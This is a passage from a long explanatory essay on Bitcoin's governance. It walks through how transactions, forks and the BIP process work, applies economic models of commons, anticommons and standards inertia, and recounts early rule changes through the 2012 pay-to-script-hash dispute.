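# The tragedy of the commons and Bitcoin: can a decentralised network improve itself?

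## How Bitcoin works and who can change its rules

Bitcoin is a digital currency and the network of computers that keeps its accounts. A person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed it in 2008 and released the software in January 2009. No company, foundation or state owns it. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of the same ledger and check every new entry against the same rules. Their owners decide what software to run, so nobody can order an upgrade. A change to the rules takes effect only if enough developers, miners, businesses and users adopt it. Most of them don't know each other, and they often want different things.

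In what economists call the "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource that nobody owns does what makes sense for them alone, and together they ruin it. Bitcoin raises a similar problem. Everyone who holds the currency might gain from a better protocol, but improving it takes work and carries risk, and several groups can obstruct changes. How much they can obstruct them depends on how Bitcoin works.

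### One payment, from wallet to block

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben 0.3 bitcoin. Bitcoin's ledger amounts to a list of unspent outputs rather than account balances. Each output is a sum of bitcoin with a condition for spending it, usually a digital signature made with a particular secret key. Ana's wallet holds the key to an output worth 0.5. She has to spend it whole, so the wallet writes a transaction that uses up the 0.5 and creates two new outputs, 0.3 for Ben and 0.19999 as change for Ana. The remaining 0.00001 is the fee, which goes to whoever puts the transaction into a block.

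The wallet signs the transaction and sends it to a node. The node checks the signature, checks that the 0.5 output is unspent, keeps the transaction in its mempool (a store of transactions waiting for a block) and passes it to its neighbours. The rules cap the size of a block, so the payment has to compete for space. Bitcoin Optech's *Waiting for confirmation*, a 2023 series on how transactions get into blocks, describes the competition as an auction. Each bid is a fee per unit of size, so the fee for transferring a million dollars need be no higher than the fee for buying a coffee if the two transactions take up the same space.

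Miners sell the space in each block. A miner picks the best-paying transactions, adds a reference to the latest block, and then searches for a number that makes the new block's hash (a fixed-length digest of its contents) fall below a target. No known method is better than guessing, so miners run warehouses of specialised machines. The software adjusts the target to keep the average gap between blocks at about ten minutes. Most miners join a pool, which builds the block, spreads the guessing among its members and divides the income. The income is the transaction fees plus the block subsidy, which is new coins that the miner of each block may create for itself. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins, halves about every four years, and has been 3.125 since April 2024.

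When a miner succeeds, it broadcasts the block, and every full node checks all of it again. A full node is a computer that tests each block and transaction against the consensus rules without relying on anyone else's checks. If the block passes, the node removes Ana's 0.5 bitcoin from its list of unspent outputs and adds the two new outputs.

Ana's payment to Ben is now almost final. Two miners sometimes find blocks at about the same moment, and for a while part of the network follows one block and part follows the other. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, settled such ties by having nodes follow the longest chain, meaning the one with the most computing work behind it. The next block usually breaks the tie, and nodes drop the losing block. Each further block makes Ana's payment more expensive to undo. For large sums, people usually wait for six blocks, which takes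 about an hour.

A node first rejects every block that breaks its rules, then follows the remaining chain with the most work behind it. A majority of miners can therefore rewrite recent history, but they can't make a full node accept coins that its rules don't allow. Since validity depends on the software each node runs, two nodes with different rules can receive the same blocks and follow different chains.

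### Consensus rules and relay policy

A block breaks a consensus rule if its miner claims more than the subsidy plus the fees. Every full node rejects such a block, so the miner earns nothing for the electricity it used.

Relay policy is much weaker and covers which valid transactions a node will store and pass on before they reach a block. Bitcoin Core's *Transaction Relay Policy*, part of the documentation for the most widely used node software, describes these rules as local to each node and configurable. Nodes don't apply them to transactions already in a block. Under Bitcoin Core's defaults, as Bitcoin Optech described them in 2023, a node won't relay any transaction bigger than about a tenth of a block. In 2015, however, a miner filled block 364,292 with a single 1 MB transaction, and nodes accepted it, though they took an abnormally long time to check it.

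A node's owner can change its policy alone by editing a settings file. An owner who changes a consensus rule alone leaves the network, and the rule stays the same for everyone else.

### Soft forks, hard forks and splits

Take a toy Bitcoin with one rule: no block may exceed 1 MB.

Cutting the block size limit from 1 MB to 0.5 MB would be a soft fork, because every block the new rule allows is also valid under the old one. Old nodes would therefore accept every block that upgraded miners produce. If those miners have most of the hashrate (the computing power spent on mining), their chain grows fastest and old nodes follow it, so the owners of old nodes may never notice the change. If a miner who hasn't upgraded produces a 0.8 MB block, old nodes may follow it for a few minutes, then return to the upgraded miners' chain once that chain has more work behind it. But if upgraded miners are in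 the minority, the 0.8 MB block stays on the chain with more work. Old nodes accept the block and upgraded nodes reject it, causing a chain split, in which the two groups follow different chains from that block on.

Raising the block size limit from 1 MB to 2 MB is a hard fork because it permits blocks that the old rules forbid. A node running the old rules rejects the first 1.5 MB block and every block built on it, no matter how much work that chain contains. If even a few miners keep to the 1 MB limit, the old node follows their chain, and the split lasts as long as they continue mining it. If no miners do, the old node stays stuck at the last block it accepted until its owner upgrades.

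Nodes upgraded to a 2 MB limit still accept small blocks, so if the big-block miners are the minority, their own nodes will abandon the big blocks whenever the small-block chain pulls ahead. People who want a separate currency need rules that make each side reject the other's blocks, such as a requirement that every block be larger than 1 MB. Notland, Nowostawski and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution*, call this a bilateral fork and give Bitcoin Cash, which broke away in 2017, as their example. Anyone who held bitcoin before the split then had coins on both chains.

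Soft forks have become the normal way to change Bitcoin because they don't force everyone to upgrade at once. They also carry a risk that the toy rule leaves out. A soft fork that adds a feature often does so by giving a meaning to an instruction that old nodes treat as always satisfied. Under the old nodes' rules, anybody can then take coins locked with the new feature. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* (Ren Crypto Fish, Lee and Alden), the founding paper of the Bitcoin Consensus Analysis Project (BCAP), describes such coins as a bounty. If too few exchanges and payment firms enforce the new rule, one miner can include a transaction that takes them all, and the network splits between nodes that accept the theft and nodes that don't.

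### The path of a change

No set route is required, but serious proposals tend to follow the same one. An author first posts the idea to the developers' mailing list for criticism. If the idea survives, the author writes it up as a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP), a standard specification, with working code and test data. Other developers review the code. In Bitcoin Core, a small group of maintainers decides what to merge. According to *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022), a survey of governance in ten blockchain systems, the maintainers consider whether a patch fits the project's principles, meets its minimum standards and has the general agreement of contributors.

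Merged code goes out in a release, but the software does not update itself. Bitcoin Core (2025) presented this as deliberate, because without automatic updates no one can push a change onto users. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues put the median time for a node to upgrade at about 40 weeks and rising.

The release also contains the conditions for activating the new rule, either a fixed date or block or some threshold of miners signalling that they are ready. Unlike a change to ordinary software, the rule doesn't take effect when people install it. It stays inactive until the network meets the condition, and if that never happens, the rule never takes effect. Even after activation, wallets and exchanges still have to start using the rule they now enforce.

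*Updated BIP Process* (Murch, 2025), also known as BIP 3, has governed Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs) since January 2026. It sets out how to write a proposal, when it receives a number, and which of four statuses it has: Draft, Complete, Deployed or Closed. Editors check that a proposal is on topic, properly discussed and technically sound. They do not assess whether anyone is likely to adopt it, and no committee does so afterwards. A numbered BIP is still only "a personal recommendation by the BIP authors". Editors mark a soft fork as Deployed to record that the network has already met the activation conditions.

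*Bitcoin's BIP process gets first overhaul in 9 years* (Spears, 2026) recounts that by early 2024, the process before BIP 3 depended on a single editor who had no time for it, and proposals sat for months. Five more editors joined that April. The developer Mark Erhardt, known as Murch, then spent over 210 hours on the new rules. They cover a filing procedure and can't cause anyone to lose coins, but they still needed "rough consensus" to take effect. BIP 3 defines this as at least a month of open discussion, real engagement, and no substantiated objection left unaddressed. *Follow-up regarding Motion to Activate BIP 3* (Nick, 2026) supports going ahead with a list of dates: no new objections since 29 November, replies to all earlier objections on 2 December, and changes to the text on 16 December. Murch told Spears that without a defined set of participants, it isn't obvious how to measure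 agreement at all.

### Who holds what power

Notland and colleagues studied 34 consensus forks in Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash from 2009 to 2022 to find out who decides in practice. They used 1,700 samples of archived discussion, where a sample is one proposal, one thread or one day of developer chat. They analysed these using grounded theory, a method that involves labelling the material piece by piece and revising the categories until new material stops changing them. They also extracted the signals that miners had left in the blocks.

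Bitcoin's governance involves four roles. Developers propose rules, full nodes judge them by accepting or rejecting blocks, and miners enforce them by deciding what goes into blocks and which chain to extend. Users choose a wallet, and with it the nodes and currency they rely on. The paper compares the first three roles to a legislature, a judiciary and an executive, except that one person can fill every role and anyone can leave the network.

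The study's main finding is that the concentration of development and mining in a few hands made emergency repairs faster but gave no one control over a contested change. This goes against the common complaint that a few developers and a few mining pools run Bitcoin. The finding is plausible, though the evidence is thinner than the count of 34 forks suggests. The argument relies heavily on SegWit, the disputed upgrade of 2017. The study credits SegWit's activation to a plan that leading Core developers had advised against, but Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues think that plan had minimal impact. Archives of developer discussions also omit anything miners and exchanges agreed in private.

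Notland and colleagues also report the weakness that only developers can tell whether a change is sound, so everyone else has to trust their judgement. The review thread they examined for one 2015 change to the signature rules had six participants and ten comments.

"Users" is a broad category, though. An exchange and a hobbyist may both run full nodes, but only the exchange can make a miner's coins hard to sell by rejecting them. BCAP divides participants into six groups according to their incentives and powers.

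| Group | Main power | When it counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Economic nodes (exchanges, custodians, payment firms) | Deciding which chain's coins trade as bitcoin | Once a change reaches its activation threshold |
| Investors | Buying one side of a split and selling the other | Once futures or split coins trade |
| Media influencers | Shaping how much support a change appears to have | Before signalling starts |
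| Miners | Making blocks, signalling, moving hashrate between chains | During signalling |
| Protocol developers | Writing and reviewing changes, maintaining Bitcoin Core | Before signalling starts |
| Users and application developers | Paying fees, choosing software, campaigning | Modest throughout |

These ratings are the judgement of Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues, and nobody has measured them. They suspect that most people in most groups are unaware of any given proposal or don't care about it. Mining pools usually build the blocks and do the signalling for the people who own the mining machines, even those with a warehouse full of them, so the owners' power lies in switching pools.

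Bitcoin Core's maintainers have far more power to block changes than to impose them. They can block a change by leaving it out of their software, but to impose one they need exchanges, miners and users to install it, and all of these can decline. If the maintainers leave a change out, its supporters must persuade businesses to run rival software, which risks bugs, and a split if only some of them switch. The backers of Bitcoin XT, Bitcoin Classic and Bitcoin Unlimited all tried this, and none won enough adoption. The maintainers' refusal has so far worked much like a veto, although supporters of a change can still turn to rival software.

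### What would count as improvement

Kiayias and Lazos define two properties of a decision process. It is Pareto efficient if it never settles on one outcome when there is another that somebody prefers and nobody likes less. It has liveness if it can recognise that a problem is urgent and reach a decision as quickly as the urgency requires. They judged that, as of April 2022, Bitcoin's informal process could not guarantee Pareto efficiency and arguably had liveness in part.

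The Pareto test favours inaction too heavily. If even one holder prefers the present rules, keeping them counts as "efficient", and among millions of holders there will always be one who does. Under a looser and more useful standard, Bitcoin improves itself when it adopts a change that would leave most participants better off, without a lasting split and in time to help. A repair to the signature scheme that arrives after thieves have emptied the wallets fails this standard, however many people supported it.

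People disagree about which rule changes should pass. Larger blocks make payments cheaper, but they also make it more expensive to run a node at home to check the ledger. Some people doubt that the rules should change much. Notland and colleagues quote Nakamoto writing in 2010 that, from the first release, "the core design was set in stone for the rest of its lifetime". Someone who bought bitcoin because its design was fixed may lose a little of what they valued with every successful change, even if they accept its technical merits.

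## Theories of overuse, free riding and too many vetoes

Strictly speaking, a tragedy of the commons happens when people who share something use too much of it. They can also leave its upkeep to somebody else, block each other from using it, or all wait for somebody else to move first. Economists have a separate model for each of these problems, and Bitcoin faces all of them. Whether Bitcoin suffers from a tragedy of the commons is therefore several questions with different answers. For example, one rich sponsor can pay for neglected upkeep but cannot make a thousand businesses install an upgrade.

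### Overuse

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the loss, because all the herdsmen share the grass it eats. Each herdsman's sensible choice is therefore to keep adding animals. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

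A worked example shows how much value they lose. Suppose nine families share a pasture. If they keep X animals on it in total, each animal is worth 100 − X, because more animals mean less grass for each. The total return is X(100 − X), which is highest at 2,500, when there are 50 animals worth 50 each.

Each family decides only for itself, though. If the other eight families keep S animals between them and this family keeps x, its own return is

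x(100 − S − x).

An extra animal earns the family something but slightly lowers the value of every animal it already has. The two effects balance when the family keeps x = (100 − S)/2 animals, where S is the number the other eight families keep. All nine families face the same choice, so S = 8x, which gives x = 10. The pasture ends up with 90 animals worth 10 each. Each family earns 100, and together they earn 900 instead of 2,500. No family can do better by changing only its own herd, since 11 animals would earn it 11 × 9 = 99 and 9 animals would earn it 9 × 11 = 99.

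A promise to stop at 50 animals wouldn't hold by itself. Each family's share would be between five and six animals, which would earn it about 278. A family that broke the promise while the others kept it could raise its herd to about 28 and earn 772, and the other eight would earn only 154 each.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many real users escape this trap. She collected cases in which farmers and fishers had run a shared resource themselves for generations, without a private owner or state manager. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Törbel's herdsmen made rules and checked on each other, which Hardin's herdsmen never do. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in an encyclopedia entry,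 Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

Bitcoin's block space is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for others. But it is already managed. The block size limit caps total use, much as Törbel's rule capped the herd, and the fee auction determines who gets the space.

The fee goes only to the miner, but every full node also has to download and check the transaction. Suppose this costs each of 20,000 nodes a hundredth of a cent, or two dollars in all. If the sender values the transaction at $1.50 and pays the miner a dollar, the sender gains 50 cents and the miner gains a dollar, but the nodes lose two dollars, so the network as a whole loses 50 cents. Hardin's model fits this part of Bitcoin best, and the same problem underlies the dispute since 2023 over people storing images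 and other data in blocks.

It also bears on block size. Alston, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders*, point out that volunteers do much of the checking, and that fewer would do it if bigger blocks made it more expensive. Here, rules that are hard to change can protect the commons, because a block size limit would give little protection if a majority of miners could raise it whenever they liked.

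### Free riding

Software maintenance is different because nobody can overuse a bug fix. When a fix helps Ana's wallet, it still helps Ben's just as much. Economists call this a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid, and using it does not deplete it. The danger is that too few people will pay for it.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group usually won't act on a common interest, even if all of them would gain, because each gets the benefit anyway and no single contribution makes much difference. Many earlier writers had assumed that people would naturally act on such an interest. Suppose 10,000 holders would each gain $50 from a repair that costs $100,000. The repair is worth $500,000 to the group, but no holder will pay $100,000 to gain $50, and each would rather leave the others to share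 the bill.

Olson saw a few ways to solve this problem. A group can force its members to pay, as a state does with taxes. It can offer contributors something that others don't get. Or one member may gain enough to make paying the whole bill worthwhile. If an exchange would gain $150,000 from the repair, it can pay for all of it and let everyone else free ride. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and noted that its largest members tend to pay more than their share.

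Bitcoin has used all of these. The block subsidy pays miners in new coins, which slightly dilutes everyone's holdings, so it works like a small tax for security that no holder can avoid. Someone who leaves coins untouched for ten years pays no fees but still relies on miners, which is one reason people have argued since 2011 about whether fees can replace the shrinking subsidy.

No such tax funds development. Arruñada and Garicano (2018) write in *Blockchain* that volunteers built Bitcoin at first, but that this became unsustainable as founders lost interest and demands for updates grew. Donations and sponsorships then filled the gap, and critics complained that non-contributors were free riding and that sponsors had conflicts of interest. Alston and colleagues plotted accepted code changes against the number of contributors and found that a few people had made many changes while most had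 made very few. They add that developers who bought coins early have a private reason to work on the software, since wider use would raise the value of their coins.

Those facts fit Olson's model but don't prove that Bitcoin has too little maintenance. Most open-source projects depend on a few heavy contributors, and some do very well. Too little maintenance would mean that worthwhile fixes went unwritten, and counting the changes developers made can't show whether any did.

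### Too many owners

In Moscow after 1990, many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks in the street outside. Anybody who wanted to use a shop needed permission from several parties. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, used the shops as the standard example of an anticommons, a resource that is underused because many parties can each block its use.

Buchanan and Yoon supplied the mathematics in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000), using the example of a vacant lot beside a village, with free parking a mile away. If anyone can park in the lot, it fills until parking there is no better than parking a mile away. If instead one person sells green permits for the lot, another sells red permits, and every driver needs both, each seller sets a price without considering its effect on the other's income, so the lot stays emptier than it should.

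The same thing can happen to the nine families' pasture. Suppose nine owners each sell a permit, and a herder needs all nine to graze an animal. If the permits cost P altogether, herders will graze 100 − P animals. An owner who charges p while the other eight charge S between them earns

p(100 − S − p).

The formula is the same as before, with a price in place of a number of animals, so the solution is the same. Each owner charges 10, so herders pay 90 per animal and graze only 10 animals. The owners earn 100 each and 900 in all. A single owner would charge 50, admit 50 animals and earn 2,500.

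In both cases people ignore a cost they impose on others like them. A family that adds an animal takes grass from the other eight families, and an owner who raises a price drives away herders who would also have paid the other eight owners. Overuse leaves 90 animals on the pasture and overpricing leaves 10, but both waste the same amount of value. Buchanan and Yoon note that the two losses are exactly equal only if value falls in a straight line as use rises, as it does here.

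Under their general formula, n owners together earn 10,000n/(n + 1)². Two owners earn 2,222, only a ninth less than the 2,500 a single owner would earn. Six earn 1,224 and twenty earn 454. Adding a second veto therefore reduces total earnings only slightly, but adding many can eliminate nearly all of them.

Rule changes are the part of Bitcoin that looks most like this. The underused resource is the network's ability to change, and the maintainers, exchanges and miners who need to cooperate for a change to happen resemble the permit sellers. But nobody sells permits to change Bitcoin's rules, and an exchange earns nothing by ignoring a proposal. Supporters can also get around some refusals by releasing rival software, while a Moscow shopkeeper had no similar way around a missing permit.

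Buchanan and Yoon recognised that many real vetoes bring in no money. Their examples include building permits and a proposed resort in Sardinia that needed approval from several agencies, whose officials might have no interest in maximising income. Such vetoes can be harder to overcome. Permit sellers who want money can all gain by agreeing to charge a combined 50 and splitting the 2,500. But Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to compensation at all. The same may be true of a holder who objects on principle to any change in Bitcoin's rules.

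*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls the model incorrect even by the standards of conventional economics, and rejects single ownership as the answer when the resource is knowledge. The arithmetic above does follow from the model's assumptions. The objection to single ownership matters more for Bitcoin, because anyone can copy and alter its code, and only the shared network needs agreement. Putting one owner in charge of the network would remove the vetoes, but it would also remove the reason many people hold bitcoin.

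### How vetoes compound

The price model measures waste, but a simpler calculation better shows how a proposal can fail in Bitcoin. Suppose a good change needs the approval of six groups, such as the six listed by the Bitcoin Consensus Analysis Project, and each approves with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six approve is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each approves with probability 0.8, the chance falls to about 26%, so the proposal will probably fail even though each group is likely to approve it.

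Independence is a big assumption. The groups read the same arguments, some people belong to several groups, and an exchange may support a change because miners already do. If all six groups always decided alike, the chance of approval would rise to that of a single group, 90% or 80%. Conflicts of interest lower the chance, because when a change moves income from one group to another, one group's support makes the other more likely to refuse. If each group approves 90% of proposals, the worst case is that no two groups ever refuse the same one, and all six then approve only 40%. If each approves 80%, every proposal could be refused by at least one group, so none would pass.

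Not all six hold a veto, either. Media influencers can weaken a proposal but can't stop a node from enforcing it. A proposal can also be tried again. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 60% of the time. The chance would be lower if the same people raised the same objection each time.

Vetoes also block harmful changes. Suppose each group mistakenly approves a harmful change with probability 0.3. One group deciding alone would let through 30% of harmful changes, while six groups with a veto each would let through about one in 1,400. Whether that is worth losing most of the good changes depends on how much damage a bad one does. If each group approves a good change with probability 0.8, and good and bad proposals are equally common, six vetoes are better than a single decision-maker once a bad change does about 1.8 times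 as much harm as a good one does good.

A mistake in Bitcoin's consensus rules could let someone steal or create coins, so a ratio well above 1.8 is easy to believe. But this defence of vetoes doesn't justify an unlimited number of them. If bad changes do twice as much harm as good ones do good, two or three vetoes give a better result than one or six. If they do ten times as much, the best number is four. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Still, Bitcoin could be right to make changes hard and yet make them harder than it should.

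### Waiting for others to move

A change can also fail when nobody opposes it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry will not get stuck with an inferior standard when a better one is available, provided all firms have the same preferences and know everything about each other. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have. The firm before it can foresee this and will switch as well, and so on back to the first. Without complete information, firms may stay with the old standard because none can be sure the rest will follow. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

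Suppose two exchanges would each gain 5 if both supported a new type of Bitcoin transaction, but an exchange that moved alone would lose 2 on wasted work. An exchange should go first if it thinks the other has more than a 29% chance of following. If it could lose 20 by moving alone, perhaps because thieves could take its customers' coins, it needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will follow. Both exchanges may want the change and still wait, and an outsider might conclude that neither was interested.

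Better information about other people's intentions can solve this problem, but it does little to resolve a real objection. Miner signalling is partly meant to provide that information. The new rule takes effect only after signalling reaches the threshold, so no miner has to go first. But signalling covers only miners. An exchange can't read another exchange's plans in a block, and each wallet company still has to decide when to build support for the new feature.

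Farrell and Saloner's second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), examines gradual switches, in which some people have to move before others. Early adopters bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everybody else, which again favours the old standard. But the new standard can also win too easily, because people who switch may ignore the harm to those who stay behind, who are left with a standard that few others use once enough people switch. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess momentum".

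Bitcoin's preference for soft forks reduces both dangers, because early upgraders and owners of old nodes can normally stay on the same chain. But it also rules out any change that can't be made as a soft fork.

### Changes that help the whole but cost some members

Better information would be enough if everyone gained from every improvement. Arruñada and Garicano studied the harder case, in which a change benefits a network overall but harms some of its members. They compared platforms with a central owner, such as Apple's App Store, with blockchains, where each participant decides whether to upgrade.

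Suppose a network has 100 members, and belonging to the full network is worth 50 to each of them. An upgrade costs every member 4 to install. It is worth 20 to each of 30 members and only 1 to each of the other 70. If the network split into these two groups, membership would be worth 48 to each member of the larger group and 30 to each member of the smaller group.

| Outcome | Each of the 30 gets | Each of the 70 gets | Total |
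|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody upgrades | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Everybody upgrades | 66 | 47 | 5,270 |
| Only the 30 upgrade | 46 | 48 | 4,740 |

The network as a whole does best if everyone upgrades. If the 70 can act together, they will refuse, because they would get 48 even if the network divided, compared with 47 if everyone upgraded. The 30 would then lose by upgrading alone, falling from 50 to 46, so nobody upgrades. Arruñada and Garicano write that "the nodes with the least to gain dictate to the rest", and only changes that benefit both sides go through.

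The 30 could in principle pay the 70 to accept the change. The 30 gain 480 in total and the 70 lose 210, so a payment could leave both sides better off. Bitcoin has no obvious way to arrange this. Nobody has a list of the losers, the losers can exaggerate their losses, and no one can verify that a node that took the money kept running the new software.

A vote wouldn't help either, because it takes no account of how much each member stands to gain or lose. Members would vote 70 to 30 against an upgrade that adds 270 to the total. If the figures were reversed, so that 70 members gained 3 each and 30 lost 16 each, the majority would approve a change that reduces the total by 270. Arruñada and Garicano make the more practical objection that a blockchain can't hold anyone to the result. Each node's owner can ignore the vote and keep the old software.

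The 70 may not be able to act together, though, in which case the outcome depends on what each member expects the others to do. A member who thinks that all the others will upgrade should upgrade too, because a network of one is worth nothing. A member who thinks that nobody else will upgrade should not upgrade either. Both outcomes are stable once people expect them. A lasting split between two groups of equal size is also stable whenever the upgrade's benefits exceed its drawbacks for one group and fall short of them for the other.

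Arruñada and Garicano conclude that nobody in a blockchain really governs, and that leaders can only nudge people towards expecting the same outcome. They call Bitcoin's version "soft anarchy". This helps explain why arguments in Bitcoin are so often about how much support a proposal has, since people who are convinced that everyone else is about to upgrade may upgrade too.

Central owners make the opposite mistake. Suppose an update brings an average benefit of 3 per member and costs each member 4, but the owner has to compensate them for only half of that. The owner compares 3 with 2 and goes ahead, and the network loses 1 per member. Arruñada and Garicano's example is Apple's programming language Swift, whose third version broke existing code and forced developers to rewrite it or abandon it. Members put up with such changes because they have already invested in the platform and leaving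 would cost them more. Economists call this "hold-up", and people who expect it invest less to begin with.

A platform owner with a long future has a reason to treat developers better, because developers avoid platforms that treat them badly. Arruñada and Garicano think this is why millions of developers still trust Apple and Google. A good enough reputation can lead a central owner to make the right number of changes, so central control doesn't always produce too many.

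Protection from hold-up is the strongest economic argument for resisting change in Bitcoin. Someone who buys bitcoin because its supply is limited needs confidence that no future majority will raise the limit. The power to refuse changes gives them some of that confidence before anyone knows which changes will be proposed. The same power may later block an upgrade that would have added 270 to the total. People can regret losing that upgrade and still prefer to have the power, much as they accept that a constitution will sometimes stop a good law.

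### Is Bitcoin a self-governing commons?

Ostrom derived eight design principles from what her successful cases had in common. Bitcoin meets some of them unusually well and has almost nothing that corresponds to others.

| Ostrom's principle | Nearest counterpart in Bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Precise for coins and block space; absent for people, since anyone may join |
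| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Partial: users pay for block space, but node owners get none of the fee |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Partial: anyone may propose a change or refuse one, but there is no vote |
| Monitoring by users or by people who answer to them | Strong: every full node checks every block |
| Penalties that start small and rise with the offence | Largely absent: a node can decline to relay a transaction or reject a whole block |
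| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Automatic for competing valid blocks; absent for arguments about the rules |
| Freedom from outside authorities to organise | Varies by country; states tax and regulate businesses but don't write the consensus rules |
| Layers of organisation, with small groups inside larger ones | Partial: pools, companies and payment networks built on top, with no formal links for making decisions |

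Bitcoin does best on monitoring. Ostrom's farmers had to watch the irrigation canal or pay a guard, while a full node immediately detects a miner who takes too many coins, at almost no cost. Bitcoin falls short mostly in settling disputes, where it has no council or court. It is much better equipped to enforce existing rules than to decide on new ones.

Ostrom's cases are a limited guide to Bitcoin. She studied local resources that supported between 50 and 15,000 people, most of whom depended on them for a living and expected to remain neighbours. Bitcoin has millions of holders who may never meet and can sell within minutes. Her principles also describe how to prevent overuse, and a community can be good at that without being good at adopting improvements.

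Alston and colleagues view Bitcoin's lack of central control more favourably. They call it polycentric, Ostrom's term too, because it has several centres of decision and none is in charge. Developers, miners, users and businesses choose separately, but each gains from being compatible with the rest, so they have a strong reason to settle on one version. Rival currencies add outside pressure, because users who dislike how a network runs can switch to them.

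That pressure is probably weaker than it sounds. Alston and colleagues counted 13,669 cryptocurrencies in November 2021, yet Bitcoin and Ethereum, the second-largest, made up more than 60% of the market's value. They acknowledge that people stay with a large network because others use it, even when a smaller one has better features. And a user who leaves for a better-designed currency solves their own problem without improving Bitcoin.

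They also warn of a possible "tragedy of the anti-commons" if participants have too little at stake to put in the effort that governance requires. This is closer to Olson's problem than to Heller's, because the owners in Heller's Moscow had too much power to refuse, whereas here people who could help don't bother. Reducing the number of vetoes in Bitcoin would therefore not make anyone more willing to spend a month reviewing code.

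Gazi's *In Code We Trust* is more pessimistic. It argues that power in the major blockchains has become concentrated despite their promise of decentralisation, and that this concentration rewards opportunism. Gazi expects participants to keep destroying the value they share unless they set up effective governance. Gazi also recommends polycentric organisation, but says that blockchains have yet to build it. It would need coordination between stakeholders, incentives that match the rules for taking part, and a way to hold people accountable.

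The evidence is weaker for Bitcoin than for the industry as a whole. Gazi relies heavily on the collapses of 2022, particularly those of the Terra blockchain and the exchange FTX, and neither was a failure of Bitcoin's consensus rules. The proposed remedy, holding people accountable, would also be hard to apply because it requires establishing who they are and whom they answer to, and anyone can join or leave Bitcoin without giving a name.

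## The first rule changes, 2009 to 2015

### Nakamoto's own edits

For Bitcoin's first two years, almost nobody could block a change to its rules. Nakamoto wrote the software, published new versions and told people to install them. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Battle For P2SH*, a history of the first contested upgrade, credits Nakamoto with as many as eight rule changes in that time, made with little discussion.

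Most of the first rule changes came in the summer of 2010, and several were emergencies. BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* (2022) lists two bugs, fixed on 28 July and 1 August, that would have let anyone spend anybody else's bitcoins. On 15 August somebody used a third bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins, when only 21 million should ever exist. The transaction's outputs added up to more than the largest number the software could hold, so the total wrapped round like a car's odometer and looked small enough to pass. Nakamoto released a fix about five hours later. Nodes running the fix rejected the bad block, and some 50 blocks later their chain overtook the one with the false coins.

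Nakamoto added the 1 MB block size limit even less formally. The number first appeared in the code in July 2010. On 7 September, Nakamoto added a rule to enforce it, which took effect five days later at block 79,400. Adding the limit was a soft fork, but raising it would take a hard fork. From 2015, whether to raise it became the subject of Bitcoin's worst dispute.

These edits seem to conflict with Nakamoto's remark that same June that the core design was "set in stone". Gavin Andresen, a programmer, had written in the forum thread *Transactions and Scripts* that Bitcoin's small scripting language made him nervous. Nakamoto replied that the language was there because the design could not change later. With it, people could invent escrow or multi-signature payments without new rules. The remark was therefore an argument for building in flexibility at the start, which people who quote it against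 all change leave out. Two months later, Nakamoto disabled 15 of the language's instructions for safety, which removed some of that flexibility.

Nakamoto also wrote in the thread that a second, independently written version of the software would be "a menace to the network", because all nodes must reach identical results. Events over the next five years gave some support to that fear, but also a good reason to want a second version.

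### Pay-to-script-hash

Nakamoto withdrew at the end of 2010 and Andresen took over as lead developer. Thieves were emptying people's wallets, and Andresen wanted to make it easy to protect coins with several keys.

Suppose Ben wants spending his coins to require any two of three keys, which he keeps in different places. Bitcoin allowed this before pay-to-script-hash (P2SH), but Ana, who was paying him, had to put his whole spending condition into her transaction. She needed a very long address and paid a higher fee, and most nodes wouldn't relay the transaction. With P2SH, Ben gives Ana only a 20-byte hash of the condition. When he spends the coins, he reveals the condition, and nodes check that it matches the hash and that his signatures satisfy it.

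Andresen's first version, BIP 12, added an instruction called OP_EVAL that ran whatever script it received. The developers found they could add it as a soft fork by redefining one of the do-nothing instructions Nakamoto had left as placeholders. They had already merged the code when Russell O'Connor found, after 70 minutes of looking, that an attacker could use it to send nodes into an endless loop. According to *The P2SH Wars*, by the developer fiatjaf, O'Connor was writing a separate implementation of Bitcoin at the time. That kind of project, which Nakamoto had called a menace, may therefore have saved the network from a crash.

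Two replacements followed. In *BIP 16*, Andresen (2012) proposed that nodes recognise one exact pattern of output and apply extra checks to it. He admitted that this was "ugly" but thought the alternatives were worse. Luke Dashjr objected to the special case and wrote a rival proposal, *BIP 17* (2012), which replaced a placeholder instruction with a new one. Both proposals did the same job for ordinary users. Andresen compared the argument to engineers arguing over whether to join two pieces of wood with a nail, a screw or glue.

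The developers needed most miners to enforce the new rule at the same time, so they asked miners to write "/P2SH/" in each block they made. If at least 550 of the roughly 1,000 blocks in the week before 1 February 2012 carried the mark, enforcement would begin on 15 February. *BIP 17* had its own mark, a 60% threshold and a date eight days later.

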